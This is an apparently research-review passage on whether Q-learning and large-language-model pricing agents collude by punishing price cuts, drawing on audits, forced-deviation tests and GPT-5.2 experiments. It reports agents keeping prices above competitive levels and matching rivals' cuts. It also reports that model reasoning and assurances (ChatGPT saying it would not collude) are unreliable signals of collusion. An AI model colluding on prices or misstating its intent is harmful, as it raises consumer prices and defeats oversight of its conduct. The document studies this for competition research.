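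To test performance against a competitor, den Boer and colleagues used Exp3, an established bandit algorithm that ignores the rival's past prices. They set the discount factor to 0.9999 and measured discounted profit from the start, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Two Q-learners each scored 0.49. When one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26.

A firm would have good reason to avoid such a Q-learner, but the comparison is weak evidence about trained agents. It covers about 84,500 periods, and at the exploration setting used, the Q-learner still makes 71 per cent of its choices at random at the end. So Exp3 was mostly beating a rival that had not yet started to use what it had learned.

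The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that do not matter to a firm. It argues that, to collude, two firms would have to use the same algorithm with the same settings from the same moment, which suggests an explicit agreement. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) likewise finds that it is difficult for all agents to earn high profits when their settings differ. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) lets two designers each choose among 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. In the only equilibrium between the designers, prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level.

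These results bear on whether competing firms would end up with colluding algorithms without arranging it. They don't show what keeps prices high once two such agents have settled, because each agent's reactions can deter the other from cutting its price even if installing these agents was a mistake for each firm.

### Scripted rivals and hand-built rules

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether their agents would cooperate with a rival that punishes undercutting, as one might expect of agents that have learned to anticipate punishment. They paired each frozen agent with a scripted rival that followed a trigger strategy, and started each match at the cooperative price so that the script began by cooperating. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77 per cent) undercut the script within four periods. This set off its permanent punishment, and these agents never returned to cooperation.

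The agents' price index averaged 0.155 against nine varied scripted rivals, compared with 0.67 when they played their own partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

The result is weaker evidence about whether punishment deters deviation than about how a learned strategy transfers to a new rival. A frozen agent cannot learn that its new rival punishes. It can only apply the Q-table it learned with its old partner. If it had settled at a different price with that partner, it had rarely visited the match's opening state, so its first price there could be almost anything. To test whether a trigger strategy deters Q-learners, a researcher would have to let them learn against it first.

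Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether the agents' tables follow economic logic. They compared each agent's response to every price its rival might have charged, holding the agent's own last price at the usual level, with the best response of a firm that maximises only current profit. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. But a punishment need not follow that best response. An agent that answered every price cut with 1.54 would show no rank correlation with it, yet would still make most cuts unprofitable. The low correlation is better evidence that the threats are not credible than that the agents do not punish. That lack of credibility agrees with the 2020 results.

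Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ruled out the possibility that a table with a one-period memory is too simple to hold a proper punishment rule. They wrote two such rules into tables of the same size. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The second, once triggered, charges the Nash price permanently, using its own last price to track that punishment has begun. Against a rival that undercut for five periods, the first rule punished for exactly those five periods and the second never stopped. The low prices form clean bands in the hand-built tables, whereas the learned tables look like scattered noise outside the usual path.

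So the agents could have followed a tidy rule but did not learn one. Their responses could still hurt a firm that cuts its price. The direct way to find out is to calculate what the best deviation would earn.

### A cut that fails and a plan that pays

In the audit, the standard one-period price cut failed in 92 per cent of the pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then held each agent's partner fixed and calculated the agent's best plan against it, taking every reaction into account. Because the partner's table is known and the market has only 225 states, they could find this plan exactly with dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

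The best plan raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5 per cent (median 16.2, maximum 93.7). Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing an exact best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

The standard test may miss a plan that succeeds where a single cut fails, because the forced agent goes back to its own table after one period. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pair has settled at 1.78 and the rival answers a cut to 1.62 with a price of 1.54. The deviating agent follows its own table and also charges 1.54 next, and the two climb slowly back to 1.78. This is the price war from the previous section, and it costs the agent 0.17.

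Now suppose the rival's table also contains a quirk. If the agent charges 1.62 for a second period, the rival jumps to 1.93 and stays there as long as the agent charges 1.66.

| Period | Agent's price against rival's | Agent's profit | Change from usual 0.322 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 against 1.78 | 0.354 | +0.031 |
| 2 | 1.62 against 1.54 | 0.241 | −0.082 |
| 3 and after | 1.66 against 1.93 | 0.414 | +0.092 in each period |

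At a discount factor of 0.95, the plan is worth 25 per cent more than staying at 1.78, but the agent will not find it by trying a price cut and then following its old table.

This also explains how a gain of 17.5 per cent can coexist with the loss of 0.2 per cent reported in 2020. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier procedure, it changed one price at a time in the states the agents visit and assumed that the agent would follow its own table afterwards. That check finds no mistake in the example above. Game theorists often test equilibria with one-step changes, but this shortcut is valid only if no such change raises profit in any state, including states reached only after a deviation. The 2020 agents did make mistakes in those other states, and their average loss over the whole table was 1.8 per cent.

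On this reading, the average loss of 0.2 per cent is weaker evidence than it appeared in the section on exploration. An agent at 1.78 whose rival never reacts could gain about 10 per cent by undercutting permanently, but only about 0.5 per cent from a single cut followed by a return to 1.78. The average could therefore be a loss of 0.2 per cent even if perhaps two in five rivals were unresponsive. The forced cuts rule this out, because nearly all of them lost money. Similarly, in the half of the 2020 sessions that passed as equilibria, agents may have been unable to gain from a one-step change but able to gain from a longer plan.

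Differences in training explain some of the gap between the two studies. The main audit trained agents for two million periods and restarted them from random prices every 10,000, whereas the 2020 agents ran without restarts until their policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the 2020 stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent on average, and the one-period cut still failed every time. They trained only five pairs this way, so the average is rough.

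To gain 17.5 per cent, an agent that settled at 1.78 would have to draw its rival up to about 1.84 and undercut it there. A gain that large requires more than weak punishment, because some rows of the rival's table must also happen to prescribe high prices, as in the example. The audit's figure therefore reflects both a failure to deter and accidental features of the rival's table that only someone who knew the table would think of exploiting.

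A learning agent might still find such a plan. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes an experiment in which one algorithm learned again while its competitors' strategies stayed fixed. It exploited its opponent's collusive strategy with a new strategy more complex than a single undercut. Two agents that have both stopped exploring will not discover such a strategy, which is why Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the agents' prices as undisturbed rather than enforced.

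They call the deterrence incomplete, meaning that it works against a one-period price cut but not against a firm's best plan for deviating. That description is fair but covers a wide range of cases. The gain from permanently lowering the price would be a more informative measure, and a firm could try this without knowing its rival's table. Den Boer and colleagues also suggest that researchers force permanent price cuts and rises as well as brief ones.

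### Responses left over from early learning

The exploitable quirks plausibly come from table cells that the agents stop visiting once exploration has faded. These cells keep their starting values or reflect a few early trials against a rival that chose mostly at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this explains both why the tables are noisy and why the agents never discover the plans that would raise their profits.

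Early learning against a rival that chooses prices at random may also explain some of the price war. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is about 1.58. An agent in an unfamiliar state might charge the price it learned in that early period. If the usual price is 1.78, a fall to 1.58 would look like retaliation. The same fall would follow a price rise as readily as a cut, and after a small cut it would look like overshooting.

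An experiment with finer price grids fits this account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training time at two million periods and increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200. The average price index fell as follows:

| Number of prices | 15 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price index | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

They interpret the decline as weaker coordination, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. But a table with 200 prices has eight million cells, and an agent updates only one per period, so at least three-quarters of them never change. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of 1.58. On the finest grids, the agents seem to have learned little beyond how to price against a random rival, and nearly all pairs ended at the same price.

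Early learning is unlikely to fully explain the response on the standard grid. The average response was about 1.54 in the 2020 test and 1.47 in the audit, both below 1.58. The agents may have later learned either a real punishment or an ordinary best response to a low price. Researchers could check for later learning by recording when and how often each agent visited the state that a forced cut leads to. A response learned over hundreds of visits late in training is unlikely to be left over from early learning.

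### Pairing trained agents with strangers

The remaining test pairs agents with partners they did not learn with. An agent that has learned a general rule for rewarding and punishing should be able to use it with a new partner that has learned the same rule. If the two original agents have only adapted to each other, coordination should collapse with new partners.

Calvano and colleagues tried this in 2020 but let the agents keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Calvano and colleagues described the agents' coordination as almost completely specific to the pair. But because the agents were still learning, the recovery reflects both what they brought with them and what they learned afterwards.

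In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) switched learning off. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the study used a grid of 20 prices and paired agents from sessions that differed only in their random numbers. Prices fell back to the Nash level on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones.

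The audit repeated the test on the standard grid, with 2,000 random matches among its frozen agents. The price index fell by 80 per cent, from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4 per cent of the matches. The index was still only 0.138 when both agents came from pairs that had settled at the same price, so a mismatch between the agents' usual prices does not explain the drop.

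That last result needs careful interpretation because the audit averages over all 225 starting states. Suppose two agents each used to charge 1.78 against a partner that did the same. If they start at that price, each agent's table gives 1.78 again, and they will stay there as long as nothing disturbs them. But they have no shared way of returning to that price from other states.

Agents with effective punishments could fail in the same way. One agent might answer any cut with 1.54 and return to 1.78 once both firms have charged 1.54. Another might answer with 1.47 and return once both have charged 1.47. Either agent, paired with a copy of itself, would deter a one-period cut to 1.62 and return to 1.78 two periods after it. If the two were paired with each other, they would get stuck after the first disturbance, one charging 1.54 and the other 1.47, because they would never charge the same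 low price. Win-stay lose-shift avoids this in the two-price market because that market has only one low price.

Rematching therefore separates a rule that an agent follows with any rival from a convention that exists only between two particular agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show convincingly that what these Q-learners learn is mostly convention. They treat this as evidence against deterrence because they take a claim about punishment to be a claim about the individual agent. But the economic definition concerns how a firm's current price affects its actual rivals' future prices. Two firms can collude through a convention that no third firm would understand, provided that neither can profit from breaking it. Testing that condition requires calculating best replies within the original pair, because rematching an agent with a stranger doesn't show whether it could profit from deviating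 against its original rival.

The distinction matters more for predicting what happens when markets change. An agent that relies on a convention has learned nothing that helps it with a new partner, so replacing one firm's algorithm would at first lower prices. Remedies that disrupt pairings are based on this idea. The partial recovery in 2020 suggests that this effect would fade if the agents kept learning. Outcomes are even less predictable with human partners. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, results varied greatly because people used different strategies against the trained algorithms.

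Eschenbaum and colleagues found one way to make high prices carry over to new partners, which, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, was to let each agent see only its own last price. Once their learning is frozen, such agents cannot punish a rival's price cut, and neither can the agents of Schlechtinger and colleagues that saw only their own price and cost. The threat of retaliation therefore could not have supported the high prices that best survived a change of partner.

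## What language-model agents' price histories and written plans show

A Q-learning agent's whole strategy is a table, so a researcher can look up its response to any pair of prices. A pricing agent built on a large language model has no such table, because the model receives a prompt that changes every period and returns some reasoning and a price. Researchers therefore first looked for punishment in the prices these agents charged and the plans they wrote.

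### How a prompted model sets a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such agents into the standard market. In every period each agent receives a prompt containing:

1. a short statement of its task, which is to maximise profit in the long run;
2. the cost of a unit, and a price above which nobody will buy;
3. both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 periods;
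4. two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the agent wrote in the previous period;
5. instructions to write down its observations, rewrite both files and finish with a price.

The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a program. It contains no suggestion to retaliate or to avoid price wars. The agent can set any price, not just one of 15.

The model does not change during a run, and each reply is a separate computation, so the agent has to work out everything it knows about its market from the price history and its notes. In a trial with only one seller, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them after every period.

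A Q-learner in the standard market responds to 225 possible situations. A language-model agent responds to 100 periods of data and its own earlier writing, which creates too many possible situations to list and rules out the exact best-reply calculations used in earlier sections. Its replies are also partly random, so the same prompt can produce different prices.

### Two wordings of the same task

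Fish and colleagues first tested five models as single sellers, and only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. They then had GPT-4 compete against itself in December 2023 and January 2024, using two task statements. Each statement was used in 21 runs of 300 periods. In both, they asked the agent to pursue long-run profit and encouraged it to explore. The profit wording, which they call P1, adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording, which they call P2, adds encouragement to try risky or aggressive experiments and the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

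Both wordings led to prices above the static Nash level over the last 50 periods. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.689, a price index of 0.48. Prices were substantially higher with the profit wording, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit was close to the monopoly level.

Agents given either wording know the same things about demand. Fish and colleagues asked agents in each group whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and all 20 replies in each group were yes. The wording also doesn't change costs, demand or the available punishments. Both collusion and failure to compete remain possible explanations. Patient firms can sustain many different prices by threats, and the wording might just steer the agents towards one of these prices. The profit wording might also discourage agents from trying profitable price cuts, since a price cut is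 an obvious example of an action that could undermine profitability.

When the two firms used different wordings, the agent with the undercutting wording charged less than its rival and earned more. The rival charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so it adjusted to the competition. That response would deter undercutting only if the cheaper firm earned less than it could have by keeping its price high, and comparing the two firms' profits cannot show this.

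Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by changing the undercutting wording to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. If the fear of future punishment supports high prices, impatience should lower them, but the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before. The instruction was too mild to serve as a proper control, because a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers its profit sooner, and in this market the threat of punishment can deter price cuts at any discount factor above about 0.39.

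### Prices set by newer models

The GPT-4 results come from a 2023 model. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the runs that used the profit wording with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, or 0.70 and 0.55 on the price index. The average profit gain was 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, the gain under the demand formula would have been about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between the two firms.

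Tran and Yu found this kind of variation in eight shorter runs of 100 periods with the same model and wording:

| Outcome | Runs | Final price index | Profit relative to static Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, between Nash and monopoly | 2 | 0.75 and 0.88 | 1.47 and 1.50 |
| Steady, above monopoly | 1 | 2.40 | 0.61 |
| Low | 2 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 1.15 and 1.18 |
| Firms far apart | 1 | 0.70 and 2.60 | 1.29 |
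| Still falling at the end | 2 | 0.46 to 2.06 | 0.71 and 1.18 |

Only two of these eight runs look like a cartel. The average price index over the second half of the runs was 1.23, above the monopoly price, but average profit was not significantly higher than under competition. In the run whose price index settled at 2.40, both firms charged about 2.56 and lost so many buyers that they earned less than competing firms would.

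Tran and Yu also ran GPT-5.2 with an instruction that future profit does not count, a much stronger control than Fish and colleagues' version. The price index fell to 0.01, so GPT-5.2 can find the competitive price. This makes ignorance of demand a less likely reason for its high prices, although this control, like the one for Q-learners, also makes the agent's task easier.

Other models priced lower. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-wording experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were again higher with the profit wording, and 76 per cent of those runs ended above the static Nash price, but only about 5 per cent exceeded the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the static Nash price. Tran and Yu tested gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, and found price indices of 0.13 and 0.10 for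 the two wordings, so the wording made hardly any difference. Fish and colleagues report that they later found above-competitive pricing, to varying degrees, among Anthropic's and Google's models too.

Garra noticed that the two firms in a DeepSeek run usually had similar average prices, and suggested that they tracked each other's prices. Similar averages are weak evidence of this, because two copies of one model with the same instructions may arrive at similar prices without either reacting to the other.

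### Regressing a price on the rival's last price

A regression can test for reactions more directly. Fish and colleagues fitted this equation to periods 101 to 300 of the GPT-4 runs:

price now = constant for the run + a × own last price + b × rival's last price + error

If b is positive, a firm tends to lower its price after its rival does. The coefficient a measures how long such changes last. With the profit wording, b was 0.103 and a was 0.484. With the undercutting wording, b was 0.022 and a was 0.280. Fish and colleagues interpret the positive values of b as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper under the profit wording, which produced higher prices.

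The estimated reaction is too weak to deter a typical price cut. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price by 0.10 for a single period. It gains about 0.043, according to the demand formula. With the larger set of coefficients, its rival lowers its price by 0.010 in the next period, 0.005 in the one after, and about 0.02 in total. That costs the first firm roughly 0.010, less than a quarter of its gain. The regression estimates a single average slope, though, so the agents might still react much more sharply to large cuts than to everyday price changes.

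A more basic objection is that a firm maximising only its current profit also follows its rival's price, as the section on forced price cuts explained. By the demand formula, its best price moves with the rival's at a rate of

q₁ × q₂ / (1 − q₁)

where q₁ is its own share of buyers and q₂ is the rival's. At the static Nash price both shares are about 0.47, so the rate is 0.42. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm would follow a rival's price cut by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit, depending on the starting prices and the size of the cut. Both of the GPT-4 coefficients are far below this best-response baseline. Slow adjustment would not close the gap either, because a firm that moved only halfway to its best price each period would still have a coefficient of about 0.2. A positive b is therefore what one would expect without any punishment, and GPT-4's was smaller than a competitive firm's.

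Tran and Yu estimated the same equation for other models, using Fish and colleagues' prompts:

| Agent | Price index | Coefficient on rival's last price |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, profit wording | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-20b, undercutting wording | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b, only current profit counts | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b, profit wording | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.23 | 0.23 |

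The third agent has no reason to punish, because its instructions give future profit no weight. It charged the lowest prices in the table, yet its coefficient was twice as large as GPT-4's under the profit wording. The regression also gives gpt-oss-120b a slightly larger coefficient than GPT-5.2. When Tran and Yu forced one firm to cut its price, as the next section describes, GPT-5.2 retaliated and gpt-oss-120b did not.

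One could also estimate reactions to price cuts and price rises separately, since a firm that punishes undercutting should follow cuts more closely than rises. GPT-5.2's firms followed cuts by 0.44 per unit and rises by 0.18, but with only eight runs the difference could be due to chance. The version of GPT-5.2 that ignored the future also followed cuts, by 0.26 per unit, but there were too few rises for a comparison.

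The regression also works only if prices vary. The first section described two equally profitable pairs of trained agents, one that matched price cuts and one that ignored them. Both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every period, so the regression has almost no variation to fit. Tran and Yu had the same problem when they told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to hold the monopoly price and punish any undercutting. The agents held the price so steadily that b was undefined.

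### Implanted plans

Language-model agents also write down their reasons, and Fish and colleagues used these notes as a second source of evidence. The plans from the GPT-4 runs contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. They sorted these 239 with a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. By this measure, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 per cent of these came from runs with the profit wording.

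To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset a finished run to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and reran the model. They compared the agent's next price with the one it had originally charged. Three different sentences, 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 starting periods gave 3,024 comparisons. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 0.09 on the price index. When the researchers used sentences recommending undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038.

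Fish and colleagues replaced the plans and erased the insights in both experiments, but prices rose in one and fell in the other. The erased insights alone cannot explain this difference, so the content of a plan evidently affects GPT-4's next price. A simple count of phrases could not have shown this effect.

It is less clear that fear of retaliation caused the increase. One of the implanted sentences reads in part "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". The agent may have followed the instruction to avoid price drops without weighing the reason given for it. Implanting the same instruction with a different reason, or with none, would help to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the reason. The changes also affected only periods 2 to 13, long before the final 50 periods in which Fish and colleagues measured the high prices.

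Plans written under the wording meant to make agents less patient were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as plans written under the ordinary undercutting wording, but average prices were the same. If written concern were a good measure of what keeps prices high, prices should have been higher under the first wording.

Even if an agent really does keep its price high to avoid a price war, that would not establish collusion, because its rival might ignore a price cut. GPT-4 may have picked up the idea that price wars are dangerous from business writing in its training data, and it could apply that idea to any rival. Fish and colleagues say it remains an open question what in the training leads the model to avoid price wars. Their evidence that rivals retaliate comes from the regression, which cannot distinguish punishment from an ordinary best response.

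### Written intent and conduct

Tran and Yu compared how often agents wrote about price wars or retaliation with how they reacted to a forced price cut. GPT-5.2 mentioned one or the other in 46 per cent of its responses and retaliated by matching a 10 per cent cut in full. Open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses, but none retaliated. Qwen3-32B never mentioned price wars, yet it followed some cuts more closely than a best response would. It reacted similarly when its instructions gave the future no weight, so this looks more like a habit of copying prices than a punishment.

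Explicit rules are a better guide to behavior than general talk, but still not a dependable one. Nine of GPT-5.2's 16 final plans contained a rule to match a rival's lower price, if only within some range. One such rule was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Six of gpt-oss-20b's 40 final plans also contained a matching rule, but its agents did not match the forced cuts. Tran and Yu note that most of these rules covered prices near the static Nash level, where matching is close to a best response.

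Messages between agents can also sound more collusive than the conduct that follows. In a trading game where Qwen3-8B agents could send each other a short note every period, agents proposed acting together in about four-fifths of the notes that Tran and Yu assessed. None of the notes contained a threat against the other trader, and no trader responded when the other deviated. A model's assurances are no more informative. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore not a reliable way to detect collusion. Lee and Park (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Faithful yet Collusive*, based on a comparison of nine models.

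GPT-5.2 did not always follow its own plan either. Tran and Yu restarted one of its two cartel-like runs with the same price history and the same written rule to match price cuts, but told the model that only current profit counted. Instead of matching forced cuts, it then lowered its price by an average of 0.40 for each unit of the cut, which is about what a best response would be. The test used only four forced cuts in a single run, but it suggests that the effect of an implanted plan depends on the objective given with it. Fish and colleagues' results may therefore not carry over to agents with different instructions.

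## Testing language-model agents by forced deviations in copied markets

Forcing one agent to cut its price gives less clear results with language models than with Q-learners. A language model's replies are partly random, so a rival's price that falls after the cut might have fallen anyway. Tran and Yu solve this by copying a running market and forcing the cut in only one of the two versions.

### The paired test

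The test has five steps:

1. Run a market for a while, then save everything that affects what happens next. This includes the price history, the agents' notes and the sampling seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices a model makes when it generates text.
2. Start two identical versions of the market from the saved point.
3. In one version, replace one agent's price for a single period with a lower one.
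4. Let both versions run for several more periods.
5. Compare the rival's prices, and the deviating agent's profits, between the two versions.

Both versions of the market use the same seeds, so the agents should make the same choices in each until the forced price cut changes what they read. Any later difference between the versions comes from the cut.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test forces one of them to cut its price by 10 per cent, to 1.63. In the version without the cut, the rival charges 1.81 again in the next period. If the rival charges 1.63 in the version with the cut, it has lowered its price by as much as the deviating firm did. Tran and Yu call this a response of one per unit, or a full match. Under the demand formula, a firm that only maximises its current profit would lower its price by 0.43 per unit of the forced cut, which is the best-response baseline at these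 prices.

The table shows what the deviating firm earns from the cut if both firms return to 1.81 after the rival's one-period response. Gains and losses here and below are measured in units of one period's profit at the static Nash price.

| Rival's price in the next period | Response per unit | Deviating firm's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (ignores the cut) | 0 | +0.18 |
| 1.73 (best-response baseline) | 0.43 | 0.00 |
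| 1.63 (full match) | 1 | −0.24 |

An ordinary competitor's response is enough to cancel the gain from this price cut. An unprofitable cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment on its own, and Tran and Yu also require the response to exceed the baseline.

To check the copying, they ran pairs of versions without forcing any deviation. When they ran the model on their own servers, 94 to 98 per cent of the rival's decisions were identical in the two versions. With OpenAI's commercial interface, which does not guarantee the same output for the same seed, only 23 to 45 per cent were. The average difference between the two versions was close to zero in both cases, so imperfect copying makes the estimates noisier but does not seem to bias them.

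### Known punishers and control runs

Finding no punishment is informative only if the test can detect punishment when it exists. Tran and Yu therefore tried the test on Q-learners trained in the standard way. After a forced price cut, the rivals lowered their prices by 1.30 for each unit of the cut, and the cut lost money. Tran and Yu also tested the Qwen3-8B agents that had been instructed to punish undercutting by charging the static Nash price. These agents lowered their prices by 1.72 for each unit of the cut, as the instruction implies, since following it means dropping the price by 0.45 after a cut of 0.26.

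Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would dispute using Q-learners as agents known to punish deviations, because they found that a longer plan of undercutting is profitable against nearly all of them. Tran and Yu's Q-learners also lowered their prices after a rival raised its price, by 1.26 for each unit of the rise. This objection doesn't apply to the instructed model, because Tran and Yu wrote its punishment rule.

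In control runs, the language models were told that only current profit counted. For the agents trained for the study, each price was credited only with the profit it earned in the same period.

### Changing the currency

Tran and Yu also multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, as if the firms had switched to a smaller currency unit. Unit cost rises from 1 to 10, the static Nash price from 1.473 to 14.73 and the monopoly price from 1.925 to 19.25. Buyers respond to the new prices as they did to the old ones, so every equilibrium, competitive or collusive, keeps the same price index. If an agent's index changes, its price must depend partly on the size of the numbers it reads or writes, which is a sign of anchoring.

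They applied this check to six open-weight models, testing one both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They gave each agent a plain-language description of the market, a record of the last 30 periods and an instruction to maximise total profit.

| Model | Price index | Price index, all amounts ×10 | Profit relative to static Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
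| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.78 |

The currency change moved the index beyond its margin of error for six of the seven agents, all but Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-32B, which looks like a successful cartel from the first and last columns alone, charged about 15.9 in the new currency. Its average price had been about 1.91, so it should have charged about 19.1. A threat of retaliation cannot explain the shortfall, because changing the unit leaves the relative costs and benefits of undercutting the same.

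The check can miss rules of thumb that scale with cost. An agent that always charges twice its cost has an index of 1.17 in both currencies, whereas the index of an agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost falls from 0.06 in the original currency to −0.94 in the new one. A changed index shows that the price level depends on the numbers used, but the agent might still punish a price cut from that level.

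### One punisher among nine prompted models

Tran and Yu forced price cuts on nine prompted models. Besides the six above, they tested gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' prompts. By their criteria, only GPT-5.2 punished the cuts.

Most of the others followed a cut no more closely than a best response would. After a 10 per cent cut, gpt-oss-20b lowered its price by 0.23 for each unit of the cut, against a baseline of 0.41, and gpt-oss-120b by 0.42, against 0.40. Qwen3-32B's copying of some cuts looks like a habit. It lowered its price by 0.51 per unit, and by 0.48 when only current profit counted.

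GPT-5.2 matched the 10 per cent cut in full, with an average response of 1.01 per unit of the cut against a baseline of 0.37. In the following periods its price was still lower by 0.49 to 0.83 per unit. When the rival's instructions gave the future no weight, it responded by 0.45 in the first period and was almost back to its usual price in the next. The 1.01 average covers 24 forced cuts in eight sessions, and cuts within a session are not independent. Even if each session counts as a single observation, the response stays above 0.77, well above the baseline.

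Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. Tran and Yu restarted both and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival again matched the cuts in full, and the average losses were 0.28 and 0.41. But the loss was also 0.29 in the restart where only current profit counted, even though the rival's reaction there was no more than a best response. This loss was similarly large because the deviating agent's own later prices changed too. Tran and Yu therefore base their verdict on the size of the response, not on the loss.

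Matching a price cut does not always deter it, either. In the session that settled at about 2.56, a 10 per cent cut would gain the deviating firm 0.62, by the demand formula, and a full match in the next period would cost it only about 0.08, because a lower price at that level helps both firms. GPT-5.2's rule of matching cuts would therefore punish a deviation at cartel-like prices but leave one at 2.56 profitable.

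Garra reads Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 evidence as a sign that agents fear retaliation. That fear would usually have been mistaken among the models Tran and Yu tested, though they did not test GPT-4.

### What agents learn from their training rivals

The prompted models already had whatever pricing habits their earlier training had given them. To see how such habits form, Tran and Yu trained small models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, in the pricing game. Before this training, Qwen3-0.6B charged a median price of 8.60 and earned 13 per cent of the static Nash profit.

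The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays eight sessions of 16 periods that share the same random draws. Each price it sets receives credit for the agent's profit in that period and, with a discount factor of 0.9, in later ones. GRPO compares this credit with the average for the same period across the eight sessions, then makes prices with above-average credit more likely and the others less likely. If the model behaves identically in all eight sessions, no credit differs from the average and the model learns nothing.

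Tran and Yu trained the model against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced a 10 per cent price cut. The table gives the first of nine training runs for the cheating rival.

| Rival in training | Price index | Profit relative to static Nash | Response per unit | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
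| A rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Against a copy of itself, the agent learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, which happens to be close to the static Nash price. It ignored its rival. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, it still added only 0.50, so its profit fell to 11 per cent of the Nash level. The forced price cut lost money even though the rival didn't respond, because the price was already near the Nash level. Tran and Yu suggest that the copies learned no reaction because neither ever systematically undercut the other.

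One scripted rival starts at the monopoly price and then charges whatever the agent charged in the previous period. A price cut therefore wins the agent extra customers for one period before the rival matches it. The agent learned to keep its price high when training gave it credit for later profits, and to undercut when training did not. When the agent was paired with a copy of itself, all 8,000 recorded prices were exactly twice its cost. All three training runs produced a pair that priced this way.

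These are deterred agents. Each trained against a rival that copied price cuts but never cut first, so it learned that cutting against such a rival is unprofitable but did not learn to copy cuts. When two of these agents meet, their high price is a failure to compete, because either could gain by undercutting the other.

The cheating rival charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cuts it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods. The agent learned to match these cuts by copying the rival's last price. Two agents that had learned this settled on prices of twice their cost, as the deterred agents did, but each matched the other's cuts in full. They also matched price rises in full, so the rule is closer to imitation than to deliberate punishment of undercutting.

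Unlike the Q-learners' conventions, this rule works with an unfamiliar partner. Tran and Yu paired a price-matching agent with a deterred one, and both charged twice their cost. When the deterred agent was forced to cut its price, the price-matching agent copied the cut and the deterred agent lost 0.49. When the price-matching agent was forced to cut, the deterred agent ignored the cut and the price-matching agent gained 0.40. The test showed that the price-matching agent, not the deterred one, was enforcing the high price.

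### How weakly price-matching enforces a high price

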